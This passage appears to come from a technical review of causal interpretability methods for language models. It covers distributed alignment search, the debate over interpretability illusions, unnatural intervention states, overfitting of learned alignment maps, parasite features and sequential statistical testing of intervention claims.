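Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the calculation and agree that such directions will be common in MLP blocks, but reject the word "illusion". A network's states naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, and nothing prevents a genuine representation from lying partly along those directions. Removing the disconnected part of the representation may therefore weaken a genuine swap too.

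They illustrate this with the third neuron of the small network, which does carry the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the first part has no effect on the output. Using only the second part in the swap formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

This result depends on scaling, because the remaining part has a length of only 0.45, which weakens the swap. A swap along a direction requires a length of 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The third neuron then passes the test, but so does the misleading direction, because only one direction can affect the output when a network has a single output. The small network therefore cannot show how well the test works on an MLP with 768 outputs.

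Wu and colleagues also point out that the network has more than one correct description. In rotated coordinates, it computes x − x + x, where the misleading direction contributes the first x, its perpendicular partner contributes −x, and the third neuron contributes the last x. Replacing only the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this account, the misleading direction carries a real copy of the input that another direction normally cancels.

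Their objections to the experiments vary in strength. On factual recall, they note that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it could produce the source's answer without representing anything more general. This seriously limits what the result shows about DAS as researchers normally use it. The objection does not apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used new sentences and names.

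On indirect object identification, they take an IIA of 4% to mean that no relevant structure was found, since GPT-2 solves the task with about 92% accuracy. They also warn that the percentage of the preference removed can be misleading. Lowering the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the preference without changing the answer. But the model's average preference here is much stronger, with odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer usually stays the same.

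Their own experiments support Makelov and colleagues' account of where the signal is. One learned direction had an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% in the MLP. Within layer 8, IIA was 11% at the layer's input and 48% at the attention block's output. Each head alone scored about 0%, but leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the score of the combined heads the most. A near-zero IIA therefore does not show that a component is irrelevant, which weakens the case for dismissing the MLP effect based on IIA alone.

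### An idle block or two cancelling signals?

The main disagreement is whether the layer 8 MLP takes no part in the task or contains two signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that their tests cannot rule out cancellation, but they consider it unlikely because it would have to occur in block after block, and because they found a similar direction even with random MLP weights. They also assume that blocks and heads are meaningful units. If an explanation may mix coordinates from different components, the distinction is harder to defend.

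Tanyel and Ayvaz later gave a way to measure the cancellation. They prove that when the changes are small enough for a linear approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping the whole. By this result, everything in the MLP activation outside the learned direction contributes roughly −55% in the indirect-object table, which brings the total from 46.7% down to −8%. They argue that in the two-dimensional example described earlier, the perpendicular part only cancels the learned direction's effect, so its negative contribution is not a separate mechanism.

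Their results also weaken the advice to use the residual stream. At most of the residual-stream sites they tested inside the network, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than a full swap of the state, including at sites where the full swap had no significant effect. Even at the last state before the output, where a full swap transfers everything, one learned direction for sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as the full swap did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces. A full swap at the same site is therefore a useful reference in the residual stream as well.

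### Learned widths in GPT-2

Wu and colleagues also tried Boundless DAS on this task. The table shows the widths they report for the combined output of a layer's twelve attention heads, which has 768 coordinates. The comparison column gives the width they chose for ordinary DAS.

| Variable | Layer | Ordinary DAS | Boundless DAS | IIA across sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name position | 8 | 1 direction | 14.88% (114 directions) | comparable |
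| Indirect object's name | 9 | 20 directions | 46.87% (360 directions) | higher with Boundless DAS |

For name position, the learned subspace is more than 100 times as wide as one that works about equally well, so the learned width is not the minimum.

The result for the name is harder to interpret. The higher IIA suggests that the 20 directions found by ordinary DAS were not enough, but a width between 20 and 360 might have worked just as well. The boundary started at half the space, or 384 directions, so training removed only 24. If the Boundless DAS runs were as short as the ordinary DAS runs, which lasted 100 updates, the boundary may not have converged.

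The width also affects how the subspace appears to spread across heads. With one direction for name position, the heads with the largest weights were the ones that mattered most when Wu and colleagues left heads out. The differences between heads were much less clear with Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that it learns a more distributed subspace.

Some of that spread is unavoidable. Each head supplies 64 coordinates, so a subspace of 360 directions must involve at least six heads. The 114 directions for name position could fit into two heads, but the loss does not favour this if extra directions in other heads are harmless. The spread of weight in a wide subspace is therefore weak evidence of where the variable is represented. Leaving heads out and training again is a more direct test, although the new optimisation can find a different solution in the remaining heads.

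### When an unnatural state matters

A swap that activates a dormant direction necessarily produces an unnatural state, because that direction hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with every method they tested, and measured how far these were from natural states using the earth mover's distance. This is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set.

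A swap can move the state far from its usual values without being misleading. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the product unchanged. Adding v doesn't undermine a claim about what the layer computes from the state, though it could undermine one about how individual neurons contribute to that computation.

A small network from the paper shows the harmful case. It outputs A if the sum of three units is positive. One of these units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit outputs zero on all four.

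Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output nothing, and the network outputs A. The intervention produces the predicted answer through a unit that natural A inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that the same altered state can produce an unrelated third answer in a different context, so a swap that looks safe on one set of prompts may fail on another.

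Their proposed remedy is the extra loss term already described for the price task. It pulls the swapped state h towards c, the average of natural states with the intended variable values:

L = ½‖h − c‖² − ½ cos(h, c)

The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Grant and colleagues also tried a version that compares only the parts of h and c in the learned subspaces. This version reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 on an artificial task with ten classes, while IIA stayed above 99%. It also transferred better to classes not seen in training. Neither version specifically targets the harmful departures.

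In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures ranked a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as less natural than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the misleading swaps tended to look slightly more natural than the genuine ones.

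Their alternative limits the activations of later neurons to the range seen on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect remains. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside that range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement when DAS had to avoid the main natural directions at the final token. Harmful cases may so be rare in ordinary use, but the check can miss them. The interventions were in the residual stream, so the results do not show how often DAS goes wrong inside an MLP.

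A control site can rule out the simpler problem that an intervention works only by disrupting the model in general. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)*, interventions on Gemma 3 moved the states about equally far from their original values at the token of interest and at the next token, but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though the effect could still come from a dormant pathway specific to the token of interest.

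### What this means for mixed states

The risk depends on the form of the graded swap. Suppose the next layer takes weighted sums of the state and passes on only positive values. With a single mixing coefficient, each sum is a weighted average of its values in the two runs, so a unit that is inactive in both runs stays inactive at every α. The mixture could still activate unusual units in later layers.

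Swapping activations with a neuron mask can still activate a unit that is inactive in both runs. Suppose two neurons have values (1, 0) in the base run and (0, 1) in the source run, and the unit computes x + y − 1.5, which is −0.5 in both. Taking only the second neuron from the source gives (1, 1), which raises the sum to 0.5 and activates the unit. A rotation can also change a neuron that has the same value in both runs.

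Partial weights do not reveal the problem either. In the copying network, a weight m on the misleading direction gives the state (1 + 2m, 2m, 1) and an output of 1 + 4m. Mixing the whole state with a single coefficient α gives the same curve, 1 + 4α, so we cannot tell the dormant pathway from the normal one by seeing a smooth response to increasing weight. The smooth response also gives an optimiser a steady gradient towards the misleading direction.

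Even mixing two natural states of the same class can make the network stop giving that class's answer. In the example from Grant and colleagues, the midpoint between the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units output zero and the network no longer answers A. This limits one of their suggested checks, which projects an altered state onto the region spanned by natural states of the intended class. Both altered B states project onto this midpoint and stop producing the answer A, including one that had produced it through a unit that natural A states use.

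The proposed loss is hard to apply to intermediate weights because it needs natural states with the intended values. If a variable is either true or false, no ordinary prompt provides a target for a half-swapped value. For a continuous quantity such as a price, an intermediate prompt could provide one, but the experimenter would first have to establish that a weight of 0.5 corresponds to the middle price. The thresholds found between prompts suggest that it may not.

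## Overfitting: a carry-digit swap that did not transfer, and alignments found in random networks

A learned swap overfits when it works on its training examples but not on others. A low score on new examples can also mean that the optimiser never fitted the training examples. A November 2026 experiment on addition shows how hard it can be to distinguish these two failures.

### A carry digit in Olmo 3

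Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's developers publish checkpoints, or saved versions, from each stage of training. Dalton compared the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, with the final model, which had also learned from preferences and from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

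At the last token of the prompt, simple classifiers identified the carry into a column with 71% accuracy for one checkpoint and 74% for the other, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The swap was meant to test whether the models use this carry information.

Dalton used pairs of four-digit sums that differ in whether a carry enters the tens or the hundreds column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, the base might be 1233 + 2344 = 3577, where no carry enters the tens column, and the source 4128 + 1539 = 5667, where one does. Swapping the source's carry into the base run should change its output to 3587.

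Training used 1,024 pairs. Dalton used 256 tuning pairs to compare four layers and two token positions, and then three random seeds. He tested the frozen result on 64 new pairs. The best site for both checkpoints was in layer 7, just before the model computes the target column.

| Measure | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
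| Predicted answer, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out scores are 1 and 8 successes out of 64. An exact 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 64 runs from about 6% to 23%, so the test is too small to estimate the rate precisely but large enough to rule out a reliable swap. At the SFT checkpoint, only one swap in 64 changed the target digit, while more than a third altered digits that should have stayed the same, so the swap disturbed the model without transferring the carry.

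Overfitting would appear as a gap between the score on the training pairs and the score on new ones. Dalton gives no training score with these results, so the size of the gap is unknown. The tuning scores cannot replace the training score, because the rotation was not fitted to the tuning pairs. The table could result from a rotation that had memorised all 1,024 training pairs or from one that had learned nothing.

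Two details make a failure to fit more likely than overfitting. First, the learned regions cover 52% and 51% of the space, so training hardly moved the boundary if it started at half the space, as it did in the GPT-2 experiments in the reply to Makelov and colleagues. Second, complete swaps, which have no parameters to overfit, also failed. Dalton screened 31 layer boundaries and three lengths of text on 16 problems, and the best setting, eight tokens at layer 27, never produced the predicted answer on 64 others.

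Dalton concludes that these models contain readable carry information but that none of the tested swaps controls it reliably. The paper does not establish why. The model may spread the carry over many tokens or store it nonlinearly, the swaps may have been in the wrong places, the optimiser may have failed, or the model may not use a carry in the textbook sense.

### How much can a mask memorise?

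The risk of memorising depends on how many swaps the optimiser can choose from. The variable-binding mask of Davies and colleagues selected ten of LLaMA-13B's 1,640 components. There are about 3.8 × 10²⁵ ways to choose ten, so specifying one choice takes 85 bits, whereas a binary mask over 4,096 neurons takes up to 4,096 bits.

A rotation has continuous parameters, so the comparison has to count those instead. Rotating the axes within the swapped subspace, or within the rest of the space, does not change the swap. Only tilting the subspace relative to the rest changes it, and a subspace of k directions in d dimensions can tilt in k(d − k) independent ways. A subspace of 410 directions, the upper end of the widths that Wu and colleagues found in Alpaca, has 410 × 3,686, or about 1.5 million, free parameters. Dalton's subspace for the final model has 4.2 million, about 4,100 for each training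 pair.

A standard bound from learning theory turns the first two counts into a limit on overfitting. Suppose that there are N possible masks and n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, no mask's training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The table applies this with δ = 0.05 as an illustration. Neither team carried out this analysis. Davies and colleagues trained on 90 examples, and Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000.

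| Possible masks | Largest gap, 90 examples | Largest gap, 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1,640 components | 59 points | 3.9 points |
| Any binary mask over 4,096 neurons | 397 points | 27 points |
| One mask, fixed in advance | 13 points | 0.9 points |

The limit of 397 points rules nothing out, because no gap can exceed 100 points. Even a limit of 59 points would allow a mask with a training accuracy of 84% to have a true accuracy of 25%. The mask that Davies and colleagues trained on both requirements scored 84% and 82% on separate examples. The bound has to cover the worst mask in the set, which an optimiser may not find. The bound is also uninformative for rotations. Storing 1.5 million parameters at 16 bits each would take 24 million bits, and the limit with 20,000 examples would be over 2,000 points.

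The last row shows why held-out tests matter more. After training, there is only one swap to evaluate, so N is 1 however many parameters the swap has. A thousand held-out pairs limit the gap to 3.9 points for any learned swap, including a rotation, as long as those pairs weren't used to choose it. For ten-component masks, 20,000 training examples give the same limit.

There is a more specific, geometric reason to distrust a rotation trained on few pairs. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide d + 1 points in any way, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. Dalton's 1,024 pairs contain at most 2,048 prompts, each with a state of 4,096 numbers, so some direction would almost certainly separate the prompts labelled "carry" from the rest even if the labels were random. A swap along that direction would also have to change the output correctly, so the rotation would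 not necessarily memorise its training pairs. The price task had up to 40,000 training prompts, and a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can almost never reproduce random labels for that many points.

### Any algorithm, almost any network

A rotation can only turn the state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when the experimenter may re-express the state with any reversible function, called an alignment map, before swapping coordinates. Its main theorem is that some alignment map makes the network match any algorithm for the task perfectly, under five assumptions:

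- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Each layer gives different inputs different states.
- In each layer, every possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give each variable its own neuron and leave one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these is very demanding. The paper proves that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring numerical rounding. The third could fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, but in practice such models seem able to produce every word.

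The map in the proof works like a lookup table, so the network doesn't need to compute the variable itself. Each input produces a distinct state, so the map can determine the input from the state, compute the variable's value and store it in one coordinate, with everything else in the others. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates. The map's inverse can send this combination to any state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption ensures that such a state exists.

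### Perfect scores in untrained models

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To test whether training can find one, the paper used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and applied them to untrained networks. In a small network with random parameters, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% on the task of comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS.

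The larger experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, with the name position as the variable. Nonlinear maps reached essentially perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

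This goes further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. A swap can correct a wrong answer because the learned coordinates may differ between two inputs even when the variable has the same value in both. The swap then still changes the state, and the map can make the new state produce the right answer.

These scores were already on held-out sentences, so ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. But the training and test sentences shared names. When the paper used separate sets of names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map still did reasonably well.

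Neither linear nor nonlinear maps could transfer the identity of the first object in the comparison task to new pairs. A nonlinear map trained on 1,000 examples still scored over 99% on those examples, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55% on its training set. A near-perfect training score on about a thousand pairs can therefore be pure memorisation. This is one reason why Dalton's missing training score would be informative only alongside the held-out score.

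Low scores can mislead too. In the Pythia experiments, IIA often stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. In one run, the loss was flat from step 4,000 to step 6,000 before it dropped, so someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have recorded a failure to find the variable.

### Restricting the map

The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find every variable everywhere. The paper offers no general rule for choosing between them. It suggests using linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against the map's complexity. It describes the map in its proof as an extreme case of overfitting, and argues that transfer to new inputs should count for much more in such analyses.

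Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), two of the developers of DAS and a philosopher, reach a similar view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, where they connect the problem to an older one. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to such questions. They knew of no variable that a pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, which supports using linear maps in practice, but they also report that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

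Generalisation is persuasive evidence if the test is demanding enough. Testing on new sentences with familiar names was too easy, since a random network passed. Huang and colleagues used the variables from the price task to predict when the model would make mistakes, which is much harder to do by memorising.

The theorem does not apply to rotations with masks, although such linear maps can still succeed for the wrong reason. A rotated swap applies the same projection to every pair, so it can't look up individual inputs or send each combination to an arbitrary state. The random LLaMA control in the price task is consistent with this, because rotations found there did not separate the two answers. A neuron mask is even more restricted, since it can only move each neuron towards its own source value.

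### A carry swap that transfers without finding the carry

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature. A steering direction changes the output when an experimenter moves the state along it. If a swap uses the difference along the discriminative direction to move the state along the steering direction, the feature appears to control the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

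It closely resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the steering direction can be one that the model uses on ordinary inputs, so the altered state need not look unusual.

How easily this happens depends on the map. Swapping one rotated coordinate reads the difference between source and base along a direction and writes it back along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction r and write along another direction w, as long as r · w = 1:

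h = b + w × (r · (s − b))

Suppose the first coordinate of a state records whether there is a carry, and the second adds to the answer. Let the base be (1, 0) and the source (−1, 0). A rotated swap moves the second coordinate most at 45 degrees, by −1, which is half of the difference in the first. A linear map with r = (1, 0.1) and w = (0, 10) moves it by −20 and leaves the first coordinate unchanged. Such a map can therefore change the output as much as necessary without changing the coordinate that records the carry.

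The same gain amplifies small differences. If the first coordinate differs by 0.1 between two inputs with a carry, a swap between them moves the second coordinate by 1, which could change an answer that should stay the same. The paper's theorem for linear maps therefore requires the two groups of inputs to be far apart compared with the spread within each group. A similar theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

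The maps in the experiments were only slightly more flexible than those in DAS. Each was a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although no competent model of English would use gender this way.

The more troubling case is the carry in two-digit addition, one of the variables in the MIB benchmark. Swapping "no carry" into a run on 27 + 64, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of these problems, but rotations had failed to locate its carry. The more flexible map worked well on held-out problems.

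Sutter and colleagues then checked whether the model uses the two coordinates involved. Removing them in layer 20 left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unaltered model and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions. The drop is slightly larger than expected from chance variation among the random pairs, but far too small if many of the answers depend on these coordinates. They note that models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the test isn't conclusive.

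They also moved runs to points across the plane of these two coordinates. Ordinary prompts with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by ten along the other. For subject–verb agreement, by contrast, where the feature is genuine, each group of prompts already lay in the region that produces its answer. In a further test, the same difference in the carry could drive changes other than ten, which supports the view that the link came from the map.

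Carrying one into the tens column adds ten to the answer, so a direction that adds ten gives the predicted output for every two-digit problem. Testing more held-out sums would therefore not have revealed the problem with this swap, and the evidence against it had to come from inside the model.

### Four ways to overfit

The simplest kind of overfitting is to the training pairs. Experimenters can detect it by comparing the training score with the score on held-out inputs, which should contain new names or numbers as well as new combinations of them. They can also retrain the map after assigning the variable's values at random. The training score it then reaches measures how much it can memorise.

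A swap may instead depend on the template. Held-out pairs can't reveal this if they share the wording, the order of the facts and the position of the swapped token, so the frozen swap needs testing on prompts that differ in these respects. The belief-tracking subspaces, for example, differed between two collections of stories. The result also needs comparing with the model's own accuracy on the new prompts. Dalton's SFT checkpoint had an accuracy of 81.6% on sums in the usual format and 62.5% with a vertical bar between the digits, although the two sets contained different sums. If a swap's success rate fell 20 points under such a change, the model's lower accuracy might explain the whole drop.

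Choosing the best layer or seed also inflates scores, even if no single run overfits. If 24 runs all had a true accuracy of 10% and an experimenter scored each on 256 tuning pairs, the best would score about 14% on average by chance alone. A separate held-out set, like Dalton's, removes this bias. Reporting every seed also helps, since the units selected by the LSTM masks varied between runs with similar accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports both the highest and the average score over ten seeds for the comparison task.

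Finally, the optimiser may learn the output label instead of the variable. In tasks with two possible answers, a swap can score well by pushing the output towards the answer that is usually correct, as some did in the random LLaMA. Changing the answer words exposes part of this problem. A stronger check uses pairs in which the same change to the variable requires different answers, none of which is the source's answer. Dalton's sums have this property, because an extra carry can turn a 3 into a 4 in one problem and a 7 into an 8 in another. The carry swap in Llama also passes this check, so a swap can avoid overfitting to labels without using the model's own mechanism.

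### Testing while watching the results

Held-out tests can also mislead, because researchers often check the results as they arrive. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid only when the number of tests is fixed in advance. A researcher who checks after every swap and stops as soon as the interval excludes chance will eventually get a positive result, even if the swap has no effect.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to test causal claims that allows for this. The experimenter first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, including, for a mask, how often each coordinate is swapped. The same explanation may pass when each swap replaces about 10% of the coordinates and fail when each replaces half, because these are different claims.

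The experimenter then reports a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each check, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible stopping points, giving the check after n swaps a share proportional to 1/n². The table compares the resulting margins with those of the simplest fixed-size interval.

| Held-out swaps | Margin, number fixed in advance | Margin, valid at every check |
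|---|---|---|
| 64 | ±17 points | ±31 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.4 points |

Neither margin accounts for how much the scores vary. For right-or-wrong scores with a fixed number of tests, the exact binomial interval is usually narrower, as it is for Dalton's final model (6% to 23%).

A more efficient version of the sequence uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the true accuracy, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every swap at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The experimenter can therefore rule out any value whose gambler reaches 20 units. In Asiaee's experiments, this cut the number of tests needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

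The method also lets experimenters search for failures without biasing the result. Suppose that a swap works on 90% of easy pairs and 20% of hard ones, and that hard pairs make up a tenth of the population that the claim covers. The true accuracy is then 83%. If an experimenter notices the failures and draws half of the tests from the hard pairs alone and half from the whole population, 55% of the tests will be hard, and the plain average will fall to 51.5%.

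Weighting corrects this. Each result's weight is its kind's share of the population divided by that kind's share of the tests, which is 0.1/0.55 = 0.18 for hard pairs and 0.9/0.45 = 2 for easy ones. The weighted average is 83% again. Because half of the draws still come from the whole population, no weight can exceed 2, which keeps a few results from dominating the estimate.

Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of an image classifier and to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The analysis certified some claims of close agreement but showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods. The guarantee covers sampling error for the stated population only, so if that population contains one template, the certificate applies only to that template. A parasite feature would still pass if it gave the predicted answer on every kind of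 input in the claim.
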